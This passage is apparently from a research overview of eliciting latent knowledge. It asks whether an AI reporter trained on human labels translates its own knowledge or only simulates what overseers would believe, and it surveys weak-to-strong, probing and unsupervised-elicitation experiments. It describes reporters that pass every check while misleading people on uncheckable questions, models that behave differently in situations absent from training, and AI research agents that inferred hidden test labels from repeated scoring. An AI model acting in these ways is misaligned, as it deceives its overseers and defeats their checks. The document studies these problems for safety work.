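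More data can reverse this result. With a million labels and the same error rate, there are 500 errors, and listing them one by one takes about 10,000 bits, so training now favours the simulator. Christiano likewise argues that even a small advantage in fitting the labels eventually dominates in a large enough dataset. Developers therefore can't fix the problem by collecting more labels of the same quality.

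This rough model allows a third possibility. If all 500 errors involve the same kind of fake, one short rule can replace the list by telling the reporter to translate as usual but call this kind of fake a real diamond. The resulting reporter would mislead people about one trick and be honest about the rest. The rule stays the same length however many labels there are. But if overseers make many different kinds of mistakes, each kind needs its own rule, and simulating the overseer becomes the shorter way to fit the labels. This is another reason to expect a small gap to help, provided that the few mistakes the model can identify also follow few patterns.

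Christiano and colleagues' first remedy is to compare each of the reporter's answers with an alternative and penalise it only if it is unambiguously worse, rather than require it to match a person's answer exactly. People might say that the diamond is "in the vault" or "on its pedestal", and both can be right. A reporter that must predict the exact wording gains from simulating people even when those people make no mistakes. Under the comparison, an honest answer is penalised only when people are confident and wrong.

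This works less well for probabilities. Suppose a reporter gives a 10% chance that the diamond will stay in the room, and it stays. That answer looks worse than 90%, but a single case doesn't make it unambiguously worse. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this a fundamental obstacle, since developers could estimate the right probability by drawing many samples from the predictor.

Relabelling influential examples is a remedy meant for very large datasets, since taking extreme care over each of a billion labels may cost too much. To find the influential examples, developers need some questions, kept out of the training data, that a translator and a simulator would answer differently. They can then use the gradient of the training loss to estimate which labels most affect the reporter's answers to those questions. However, such questions are harder to find when the model knows little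 more than its overseers.

A method that learns from fewer examples would also widen the margin, but some ways of reducing the data needed could make imitation more likely. For example, if the predictor already contains a model of people, a reporter that shares its parameters to learn faster may also learn to imitate people faster. Developers can also avoid collecting labels in situations where a strong adversary is trying to mislead people. Christiano points out that this precaution isn't circular, because a reporter used today depends only on labels that people wrote before today.

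None of these remedies helps if training prefers the simulator even with perfect labels.

### Whether translation is simpler than simulation

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes the hope behind training on easy questions, which is that there may be a simple way to translate a model's picture of the world into ordinary language. In the simplified case with two Bayes nets, the translator needs only a description of how each human concept appears in the predictor's net. The simulator needs the whole human net, including how the concepts relate to each other and how people reason from what they see. If developers trained a separate reporter just to say where the diamond is, the translator would need only a few concepts, but the simulator would still need most of the human net.

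The translator loses this advantage if the predictor's concepts are very different from people's. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor follows individual cells. People see only how many cells are on in each large block, but they know some objects and how these move. To translate, the reporter must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, whereas to simulate people it needs only their rules for how the objects behave. As the objects include more cells, the patterns lengthen faster than the rules, so translation can eventually become more complicated than simulation.

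This counterexample seems less threatening near human level. It requires a predictor with a very large or very fine-grained model of the world, while a model that knows little more than people may well represent the world mostly in terms of doors, cameras and diamonds. Christiano and colleagues consider a deep mismatch about physics unlikely. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which parts of the model's reasoning don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. In 2021 they thought that translating existing models' reasoning into human concepts might already be quite complicated. A model can reach 92% accuracy with familiar concepts or with strange ones, so one that knows little more than people may still use very different concepts.

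A more immediate difficulty is that the simulator may be able to reuse an existing model of people. Christiano's post on teaching honest answers illustrates this with invented numbers. A model of the world takes a trillion bits to describe and already includes people. Translating that model into language takes another 10,000 bits. Predicting what people will write takes only 1,000 bits, because the reporter only has to locate the part of the model that determines which answers enter the training data. If each extra bit halves a reporter's prior probability, training favours the simulator by a factor of 2^9,000, even with perfect labels.

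Language models fit this description well, since their initial training consists largely of predicting what people write. That training doesn't directly reward a model for examining and reporting its own internal state. A small knowledge gap between the model and its overseers doesn't help, because a model can predict people very well without knowing much more than they do.

However, learning from human text should also make translation simpler, because a language model has already learned to connect many of its concepts to words, unlike a predictor trained only on video from the vault. Christiano wrote in the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* that GPT-3's initial training was "fairly likely to be adequate" to favour the truth once a reporter also had to pass enough checks for plausibility. He was much more sceptical about other domains. A predictor trained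 on video might have no model of people for the reporter to reuse, but Christiano and colleagues warn that the reporter could build its own, and that this might still be simpler than translation.

### Changing what training prefers

Developers could also try to change the inductive bias by penalising reporters for using a lot of computation. This should favour the translator if looking up what the predictor has already worked out is faster than reasoning through the whole situation as a person would. But if people can easily work out the answers to the training questions, a simulator can too, and the penalty may do little to discourage it.

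A time penalty can even create a new kind of bad reporter. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a robber rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond and will steal it only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, the reporter can infer what people will believe before the predictor has computed whether the robber will take the diamond. To save time, the reporter can stop there and answer that the diamond is safe. If similar shortcuts save time on the training questions without causing errors there, training may favour them.

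Christiano tried to remove the simulator's advantage in simplicity by making translation reduce the information needed elsewhere in the model. The model gets two outputs, one for translating its beliefs and one for predicting people's answers, and training requires them to agree on questions that people answer correctly. An account of what words mean then limits how the people in the model can use those words, so the model needs less additional information to describe those people. In his example, the two outputs would need 11,000 bits, but the agreement reduces this by 10,000. The remaining 1,000 bits are the same as for the simulator alone.

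That only produces a tie. To break it, Christiano would add questions that people first answer wrongly and then correct after a more complex labelling process. A simulator of their first answers would get these questions wrong, but a simulator of the complex process would still fit. The plan therefore relies on the second simulator being more complicated than the first, at 2,000 bits in his example. He described these assumptions as "somewhat-heroic" and said that the first step could at best produce a tie.

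Stricter plausibility checks are another option. Christiano argued in the 2021 comments that each additional check rules out more ways to answer badly, until the question becomes whether telling the truth is the easiest remaining way to pass. The commenter who was optimistic about assisted oversight was much less convinced, and thought the checks would leave a whole range of reporters, from completely honest to consistent but often inaccurate, rather than a few isolated possibilities.

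Near human level, the commenter's objection may be less worrying, because people can more often tell true answers from merely plausible ones. But the checks still don't directly favour the translator on the few questions that fool everyone.

### What a model near human level represents

The argument so far assumes that the model has its own beliefs for a reporter to translate. In late 2022, Collin Burns, who had helped develop a way to find truth-like features in a model's activations without labels, questioned whether language models had such beliefs yet. He guessed that their truth-like features corresponded very roughly to what a human would say is true, "and that's it". He expected future models with superhuman knowledge to also represent what they themselves took to be true.

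A model trained on human text benefits from a separate feature for truth only when it helps predict the text. It doesn't help when people are right, because "what is true" and "what people would say" then give the same prediction. When people are wrong, their mistaken opinion is often the better guide to what they will write next. A model that could rarely detect people's mistakes would therefore gain little from having one feature for truth and another for what people would say.

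Burns also explained why a more capable model might develop the second feature. Suppose a prompt lists questions that no human can answer, each followed by the correct answer. A sufficiently good predictor should expect the next answer to be correct too, and it needs to represent the truth to predict that answer. He thought a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, so developers who found them all might need one to three more bits of information to pick out the model's own beliefs. Even if they needed ten bits, they would be choosing among only 1,024 candidates.

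Christiano replied that the existence of such a feature wasn't enough. He saw the core question as whether decoding the truth from the model is simpler than using the model's knowledge to produce whatever answer minimises the training loss. If a simple linear function of the activations could recover the truth, honest reporting would be much simpler than almost any form of cheating, and methods with or without labels would probably work. But he was much less clear on why claims that humans don't understand would be represented so simply.

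Still, he gave better than even odds that reporting the truth would be simpler, at least for some time past human level. He thought the approaches Burns had sketched would all fail only in rather strange circumstances. He worried most about models whose beliefs are no longer tied to human language, and wanted to know whether the methods would work on systems such as Go-playing networks, which don't learn from true sentences. Burns was about 75% to 80% confident that a superhuman language model would represent truth in a usable way, mostly because developers might be able to easily prompt or modify a model to make it do so.

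This is probably the most favourable expert judgement for the small-gap argument on this point, because Christiano's odds cover the range of ability that the argument needs. But the odds are too low for developers to skip checking. If developers started with a 60% chance that they had trained a translator, six repeated mistakes in the earlier test would still leave odds of about 23 to 1 that the reporter was a simulator.

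Burns and his colleagues returned to the issue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where they trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. They warn that their results may be too encouraging. The strong models had learned to predict human text but had not been trained specifically to predict their weaker supervisors, so imitating those supervisors may have been harder for them than imitating humans will be for a future model with human supervisors.

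The paper's second concern is about knowledge that models have seen people express. Its tasks included simple science questions, and similar questions had very likely appeared in the models' training text. Superhuman knowledge might come from reinforcement learning or other training that doesn't imitate people, and the researchers suspected it would be harder to elicit. Such training could also make Burns's 2022 guess out of date, because rewarding a model for solutions that actually work favours distinguishing the truth from what people would say.

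But a model that often outperforms its overseers doesn't necessarily represent this distinction. Cunningham points out that people tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts human text may answer questions about water like a hydrologist, about insects like an entomologist, and about astrology like an astrologer. It could beat any one overseer on most subjects while representing only what the relevant expert would say.

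Human text contains observations as well as opinions, so a model trained on it might learn something no expert knows. Cunningham imagines a language model trained on astronomical records that contain a pattern nobody has noticed. The model might give the position astronomers would predict if asked where Venus will be on a certain date, but use the pattern to give a more accurate position if asked to complete a record of where observers saw Venus that day. He had no clear example of a language model doing this in 2023, but the thought experiment shows how the wording of a question could determine whether a model draws on human opinion or on its best prediction.

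If a predictor near human level has only one truth-like feature, a reporter that reads this feature is both a direct translator and a simulator of well-informed people. It can pass every test of honesty, because the predictor has no separate belief that the reporter could misreport. If developers then train the predictor further and it learns a way to fool the camera that no human knows about, it may represent the theft in a new feature, while the old one still tracks what an expert would conclude from the video. A reporter that keeps reading the old feature would then be a human simulator, even though the reporter itself hasn't changed.

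## Experiments that train on labels from a weaker overseer

Researchers can test some of these guesses by training a capable model on answers from a less capable source and seeing whether it repeats that source's mistakes. Most of these experiments replace the human overseer's mistakes with those of a small language model or with an error the researchers invented. How much they reveal about human simulators depends on where the mistaken belief came from and whether the capable model could represent it separately from the truth.

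### Weak-to-strong generalization

For *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do, which they call the ceiling. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

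A student that reproduces its supervisor's answers exactly has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. On 22 language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when their supervisors were close to them in training compute, but almost none with the weakest supervisors. Students did worst at predicting which ChatGPT responses people would prefer. They usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when their supervisors were fairly close to them in compute.

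Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, apparently because the student had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. When the gap was small, accuracy typically kept rising.

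The researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between supervisor and student was small, the term helped little or did some harm.

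These supervisors made real mistakes, but they were small networks, and the students had no practice in predicting a small network's mistakes. To see what happens when imitation is easy, the researchers added the supervisor's label to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the supervisor by copying one word. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

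Another test held the number of wrong labels constant and changed only how predictable they were. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a language model's representations of science questions, with a student learning from a supervisor's labels. The supervisor used some of the features available to the student, so the student could predict the supervisor's answers exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. This fits the theorem of Friedl and colleagues, in which only mistakes that the model can learn to predict force it to simulate the evaluator.

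### Which errors a student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for linear students, whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. In the simplest case, the student can represent only some functions of the input. Training filters out the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent and passes on the rest in full. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 when it can't represent their largest mistakes and 6 when it can.

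A developer may not be able to tell from unlabelled data whether a model trained by a supervisor will do better or worse than that supervisor. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that would produce identical observations. A model that learns from one particular supervisor does better than that supervisor under one truth and worse under the other. Comparing several supervisors doesn't solve the problem, because their disagreements don't reveal an error they all share. The developer needs some correct labels, and careful checks are the obvious way to get them.

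Human misconceptions are probably the kind of error that a language model inherits, since its training text contains many of them. Li and Cai's proofs don't cover networks whose representations change during training, so this is only an analogy. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, within its own framework, that training on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the truth.

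A small gap may also remove one of the reasons why students outperform their supervisors. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), existing theories usually give the student some advantage over the supervisor, such as greater capacity, stronger regularization (penalties that discourage complicated solutions) or stopping training early. The paper examines whether any such advantage is necessary. If students outperform their supervisors because of greater capacity, a student only slightly more capable than its overseer has less protection from the overseer's errors. Developers can still use regularization or early stopping when the gap is small.

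### Looking for the truth inside the model

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and train a *probe*, a simple classifier, on its internal activations. In 2022, Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. It takes pairs of prompts such as "Is this claim true? Yes" and "Is this claim true? No", and looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. Across ten language datasets, CCS was more accurate than asking the model directly.

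But other things besides truth behave this way. For example, a character in the prompt who thinks a film review is positive doesn't also think it is negative. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS can detect whether a statement agrees with such a character, or whether the prompt contains some irrelevant word, instead of whether the statement is correct. Canavan and colleagues describe this result and test more methods against it. The experimenters stated the character's opinion in the prompt, so the model could easily represent it.

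In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained a false belief into models that also knew the truth. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a wrong rule when it mentioned Bob. For addition, Bob's rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's.

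Labels for Alice's questions fit both "what is true" and "what the person named here would answer", much as an overseer's correct labels fit both the direct translator and the human simulator. The best type of probe mostly followed the truth, recovering 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful performance. The researchers measured performance as the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one. When they trained the probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it still recovered 75% of the gap. It scored 0.79 on these hard questions, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers.

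Probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while some on later layers followed whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues chose the layer by a rule that doesn't use Bob's questions, but they proposed the rule partly because they had seen this pattern. Their fine-tuning had also just taught the models both answers, which may have made the two unusually easy to separate. A misconception that a model has picked up from ordinary text could be harder to separate from the truth.

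CCS did worse in this setting. It recovered 54% of the gap on the hard questions when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from everybody's questions together. The extra data gave it more chances to find something other than truth, even though a method that needs no labels should benefit from more data.

### Labels that fit together

A newer method got much better results without labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. The search starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the others, and fixes contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true. It keeps the change if the whole set fits together better, and occasionally even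 if it doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

They used versions of Llama 3 that had received no training beyond predicting text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on individual people's labels | Trained on labels from the search | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1 | – | 77.0 | 67.0 |
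| Judging answers that involve common misconceptions | 92.0 | – | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | – | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Identifying an author's gender | 80.5 | – | 79.7 | – |

The second task uses TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, so people actually hold the competing beliefs, and these probably appear many times in the model's training data. Labels that marked every misconception as true might also have fitted together well, but the search found mostly correct labels. This is some evidence that the model doesn't default to popular opinion. It could still default to informed opinion, because people have also written many corrections to these misconceptions.

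The gender task goes beyond what informed people can do. The model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to pick the man's. It was right on about 80% of the test pairs, compared with 60% for five people hired for the study. The correct answers came from what the bloggers said about themselves, not from anyone's judgement of the posts. If the search had settled on what a reader would guess, accuracy should have been much closer to 60%. The researchers didn't check whether the model could predict readers' guesses, so a simulator of readers may not have been readily available.

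They also prompted the model with people's labels for 48 pairs, and it performed below its ability. But only about 26 of those labels were right, barely better than chance. The model may have been copying the mistakes in the labels, or it may have been unable to tell what the labels meant.

The search can find only concepts that the model already treats as important. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Whether somebody has tampered with the camera is a more natural concept, but a developer would still have to hope that the model organises its labels around it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a related theoretical condition: methods of this kind succeed when the model's prior expectations are a good approximation to the process that generated the data. This condition is more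 plausible for school mathematics than for a form of tampering that nobody has described.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used the method with Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses. They trained a reward model on those labels, then trained an assistant with that reward model. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. However, the reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on the same number of production-quality human labels. On two difficult tests, the reward model trained on human labels reached 66%, while most of the others were close to chance.

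This loss matters more when the gap between the model and the overseer is small. In the running example, the overseer is right and the model is wrong on 3% of questions. A method that ignores the overseer gives up this knowledge, which is more than half as much as the 5% that only the model has.

### A professor's opinion against the right answer

One of Canavan and colleagues' stress tests directly pits a human belief against the truth. They showed Llama 3.1 8B a maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, then added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The professor's belief was artificial and carried no information, but the model could easily represent it.

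Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding odd punctuation to one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than two. A method that always followed the professor would be right half the time. A method that would otherwise score 75% would therefore lose ten points if it followed the professor on about 40% of the problems and ignored the professor on the rest.

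The methods included CCS, prompting with labels that the model had generated and refined itself, and a probe trained with correct labels on the much easier task of comparing two numbers. Training the probe this way resembles supervision by an overseer who labels only easy questions. The probe's training data contained no incorrect labels and no professors' opinions, so it neither favoured nor discouraged deference to a stated opinion.

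The methods were worse at finding the truth when the competing feature was political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a public statement was factually correct, nearly all methods produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were some combinations of many probes. Political leaning is a feature of the statements rather than somebody's belief about whether they are true, but the result still shows that asking for the truth doesn't ensure that a method will find it when something else stands out more.

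Another of their tests, closer to looking for rare tampering in the vault, used sequences of computer commands, some of which installed malicious software. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only the number-comparison probe scored above 0.75 at ranking safe sequences over malicious ones, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with the smaller one. A small knowledge gap creates a similar imbalance, because the overseer is right on almost all the available examples.

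Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning on weak labels, which the professor's opinions might influence more or less than they influence these methods. They also warn that such failures can go unnoticed. Developers would use these methods mostly where they have no correct answers to check against, and labels that track a professor's opinions can look orderly.

### From easy questions to hard ones

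A reporter trained only on questions that overseers are sure about has to be honest on harder ones too. Burns and colleagues tested a version of this with chess puzzles, which are rated for difficulty by how people do on them. They trained models on puzzles rated no higher than a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1,300. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 and above, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

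*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found a similar pattern on six benchmarks, with the questions sorted into ten levels of difficulty. Training helped less as the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions grew, whether the training questions were easier or harder. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reported more encouraging results. Qwen models trained on 802 easier planning problems improved on harder ones with every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and a form of reinforcement learning worked best.

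These results support the small-gap argument if the questions only the model can answer are only slightly harder than the ones people can label. That assumption seems reasonable for routine questions about the vault. It is less convincing for tampering, because a question about a well-made fake may not resemble a harder version of any question the overseer has labelled.

Failure on a hard question isn't evidence of simulation. A chess model may choose the wrong move because it can't find the right one. To test for simulation, researchers would need to use puzzles that the model can solve when asked in another way, and check whether it chooses the move that a weaker player would choose.

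### Methods found by automated research

Better training methods might reduce copying considerably. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The task was to judge which of two chat responses was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, for about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

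One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, uses CCS to find a truth-like direction in the student. It relies mostly on examples where that direction agrees with the supervisor's label, then adjusts the student until it gives the same verdict whichever response comes first. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about each example and corrects the labels accordingly, which keeps what the supervisor would say separate from what is probably true. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly argues that the use of weak labels should depend on whether the student already knows the answer.

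The score of 0.97 probably overstates what overseers could achieve. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they used the correct labels to choose their methods. Some worked out individual test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. Nobody can offer this kind of scoring for questions that people can't answer.

When the researchers applied two of the methods to new tasks, one worked on both mathematics and coding and the other only on mathematics. They also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect this was because they didn't extract a clear enough signal from the base model, not because the method can't work at that scale.

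Developers whose model knows little more than its overseers are better placed than most to use this approach, because careful checks could provide the scores. But the search would then favour methods that work on questions people can check, and a student that simulates the checkers would score very well.

### What these results imply for a small gap

Mallen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that simulation isn't always the default. Their models could produce both the true answer and Bob's, and the probe's training labels did not favor the truth over what the named person would say. If probes defaulted to simulating that person, they would have repeated Bob's mistakes and recovered almost none of the gap, but they recovered 89% of it.

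The experiment with the supervisor's verdict in the prompt had the opposite result, with a PGR of almost exactly zero. The student could predict every one of the supervisor's mistakes in the training labels, so simulating the supervisor fitted the labels better than reporting the truth did. A small knowledge gap should bring developers closer to Mallen and colleagues' situation, because fewer of their labels will be wrong in ways that the model can recognise. However, the predictability of the remaining errors matters more than the size of the gap.

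Results are mixed on whether students recover more of the gap when it is small. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label pictures for two stronger vision models. The model with a ceiling seven points above AlexNet's accuracy recovered 58% of the gap, and the one with a ceiling 18 points above it recovered 42%. Both students had learned from unlabeled images, so they weren't drawing on human-written descriptions. On the language benchmarks, though, larger students recovered more of the gap, and on chat preferences even small gaps were hard to close.

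PGR is also a poor measure when the gap is small. In the running example, the overseer is right on 90% of questions and the model on 92%. With 1,000 test questions, chance typically shifts measured accuracy by about one point, half the gap. On one of Mallen and colleagues' datasets, where the floor and the ceiling were almost equal, the PGR was −23.8.

Even an exact PGR can fail to show that a student copies its overseer's mistakes. Suppose a student learns the right answer on all of the 3% of questions where only the overseer was right, but repeats the overseer's mistake on half of the 5% where only the model was right. Its accuracy is 92.5%, so its PGR is 1.25, above the value of 1 that indicates full recovery, even though it misleads people on half of the questions where the model knew better.

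None of these experiments trains a model on real human mistakes that it can predict, then counts how many it repeats on questions where other evidence shows it knows the answer. Researchers would learn more from this direct count. With a gap like the one in the running example, about 500 of 10,000 questions would be suitable.

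## Where the argument stops as the model's knowledge grows

Counting how often a reporter repeats its overseer's mistakes requires questions on which the model is right, the overseer is wrong and somebody can establish the answer. Such questions become more common at first, as the model learns more than its overseers. They may later become rarer if careful checks can't keep up with what the model knows.

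### Three stages of a growing gap

Some invented figures illustrate the order in which problems appear. Suppose the model alone is right on 2% of questions at an early stage, 10% at a middle stage and 40% at a late stage. Careful checks can settle 90% of those questions at the early stage, 60% at the middle stage and 10% at the late stage.

| Stage | Only the model right | Share of these that checks can settle | Checkable cases | Uncheckable cases | Random checks needed to expect six checkable cases |
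|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 0.2% | about 330 |
| Middle | 10% | 60% | 6% | 4% | 100 |
| Late | 40% | 10% | 4% | 36% | 150 |

The first conclusion to fail is Harmless, which says that a human simulator would seldom mislead people. A reporter that repeats the overseer's first belief misleads people on 2% of questions at the early stage and 10% at the middle stage. Detectable, the conclusion that developers would catch a human simulator, is stronger at the middle stage than at the early stage, because developers need less than a third as many checks. After the middle stage, the gap between the model's knowledge and the overseer's grows fourfold, but the share of it that checks can settle falls to a sixth of its earlier value, so checkable cases become rarer.

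Even at the late stage, developers could easily catch a reporter that copies the overseer's first beliefs. Suppose the model and the overseer are both wrong on another 2% of questions at every stage, and checks expose these shared mistakes as often as the overseer's other mistakes. A direct translator then repeats half of the overseer's exposed mistakes at the early stage, but only one in 21 at the late stage. If a simulator repeats 90% of them, six repeats in a row favour a simulator by about 34 to 1 at the early stage, while just two in a row favour it by more than 350 to 1 at the late stage.

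A reporter that simulates the checker would escape detection. It misleads people only in the uncheckable cases, which number 20 in 10,000 questions at the early stage, 400 at the middle stage and 3,600 at the late stage. The small number of such cases is a reason to think the reporter might do little harm at the early stage, but not at the late stage.

The middle stage therefore seems the best time to test whether a training method produces a reporter that copies first beliefs. Developers would miss this chance if they went straight from a model that knows little more than they do to one that knows vastly more. They shouldn't yet rely on the reporter for anything important at this stage, since they already can't check the answers to 4% of questions.

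### Why trouble may come soon after human level

Christiano and colleagues warn that methods may fail soon after human level, and this applies once a model becomes superhuman "in key domains". A model could be superhuman at camera software, for example, while remaining mediocre at most other things. They add that rapid AI progress would make the problem much worse.

Developers might get no clear warning if they track only how often a check shows that the model knew better than they did. In the invented figures, this happens on 1.8% of questions at the early stage, 6% at the middle stage and 4% at the late stage. A developer who measures 4% can't tell from this rate alone whether the gap is still approaching the middle stage or is already far beyond it. The share of checks that end without a verdict might be a better warning sign, but it would miss cases in which a good fake leaves the inspector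 confident and wrong.

Christiano and colleagues also explain why checks might fall behind even if people had excellent AI assistants. Suppose the assistants propose hypotheses, run experiments and honestly explain the results, so that people learn science much faster. The predictor has meanwhile learned by *gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks, which makes many small adjustments to reduce the network's errors. Gradient descent keeps whatever improves the predictions, even if no one could understand it, while assisted science adds only what people can understand. There is no particular reason why the two processes should need the same amount of computing to acquire the same knowledge, and either could need less for a given kind of knowledge.

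If gradient descent needs much less computing than people do to learn the same things, people will run out of computing before they have learned everything the predictor knows. A reporter that simulates people with assistants would then pass all their checks but miss tampering that depends on anything they hadn't learned. Christiano and colleagues imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks to predict how living systems behave, and people know nothing about these networks except that their predictions are good.

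A calculation shows how this could produce the pattern in the table. Suppose gradient descent uses one unit of compute for each of the 1,000 facts a model learns. Explaining a fact to people takes five units, and developers have 100 units for explanations, a tenth of what training used, so they can explain 20 facts. That is all of the missing facts if people are missing 20, a fifth if they are missing 100, and a twentieth if they are missing 400. The share that people can learn falls even though each explanation still takes five units.

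These figures are invented too, and the result depends heavily on how much of the budget each explanation uses. If explaining a fact took a fifth of a unit, the same budget would cover all 400. A small gap helps because developers can then use more of the budget on each explanation.

Understanding an answer may also take much less work than discovering it. Christiano and colleagues discuss a speculative method called imitative generalization, which searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them make the best predictions. In the worst case, the new picture no longer contains anything recognisable as a diamond or a robber. They compare this to aliens giving humanity the program that simulates our universe, along with the means to run it and watch ourselves walking around. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the program's rules from scratch.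 Once they had the program, though, they might match its parts to familiar objects within a few years, because the right match could be obvious when they saw it.

This is a reason for hope, but the three aren't satisfied with it. They want to explain how people would recognise the right match for any predictor, and they don't expect developers to have time for such a study. Until somebody has a method for finding the match, developers still have to train a reporter to translate, and they may get a simulator instead.

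Some knowledge may also be hard to put into words, however much effort goes into it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues imagine an AI debater that has to persuade a judge which word is most likely to come next in a document. The debater may have a good sense of the right word but be unable to state all the patterns behind its judgement. Training it to win debates may then reward it for choosing a word that is easier to defend. The same could happen wherever recognising patterns works better than explicit reasoning, which is also where people most need an assistant to explain what it knows.

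### Whether a good record carries over to a larger gap

Suppose a reporter answers 1,000 questions at the early stage, and careful checks settle all of them and find no mistakes. Leaving aside the predictor's own errors, developers can then be about 95% confident that the reporter's error rate on questions of this kind is below 0.3%. That result alone doesn't justify trusting the same reporter, or the same training method, when the model knows far more.

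A direct translator gives true answers, while a simulator of the developers' checks gives true answers wherever a check could settle the matter and elsewhere says what people would conclude. Both would produce the record of 1,000 right answers in a row, so the record doesn't change the odds between them. If developers initially thought there was a 60% chance that they had a direct translator and a 40% chance that they had a simulator, they should still think so afterwards. The two would give different answers on 0.2% of questions at the early stage and on 36% at the late stage.

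The second description can be stated simply as "the reporter says what a careful inspector would conclude." It sounds contrived when it is phrased as the first description with an exception added, so people's usual preference for the simpler of two explanations that fit may not rule it out. The reporter might well learn to do this as easily as it learns to translate, especially if the model is already good at predicting people.

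In practice, the reporter would also have to change, because an old reporter may keep reading features that no longer contain all of the predictor's knowledge. If developers retrain it, they again can't be sure whether the new reporter will simulate human beliefs. Conditions are also less favourable than before, because a larger gap between the model's knowledge and the overseers' gives overseers more chances to write labels that favour simulation.

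Christiano and colleagues raise a further worry about predictors that run their own internal optimisation. A sufficiently powerful model of this kind probably knows whether a situation could plausibly have appeared in training. If it is reasoning about how to do well in training, its answers could change completely in situations that couldn't have appeared there. It could probably recognise that questions nobody can check are among those situations.

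Developers can get better evidence by holding back some of their checks. Suppose they train the reporter using only inspections of the vault, and save its early answers to 10,000 questions. On 20 of these, the predictor is right and an inspector would be wrong. A year later, a new scanner settles ten of the 20. A direct translator would have answered all ten correctly, while a reporter that simulated the inspector would have got nearly all of them wrong. Even a few such cases would distinguish the two far better than another 1,000 inspections.

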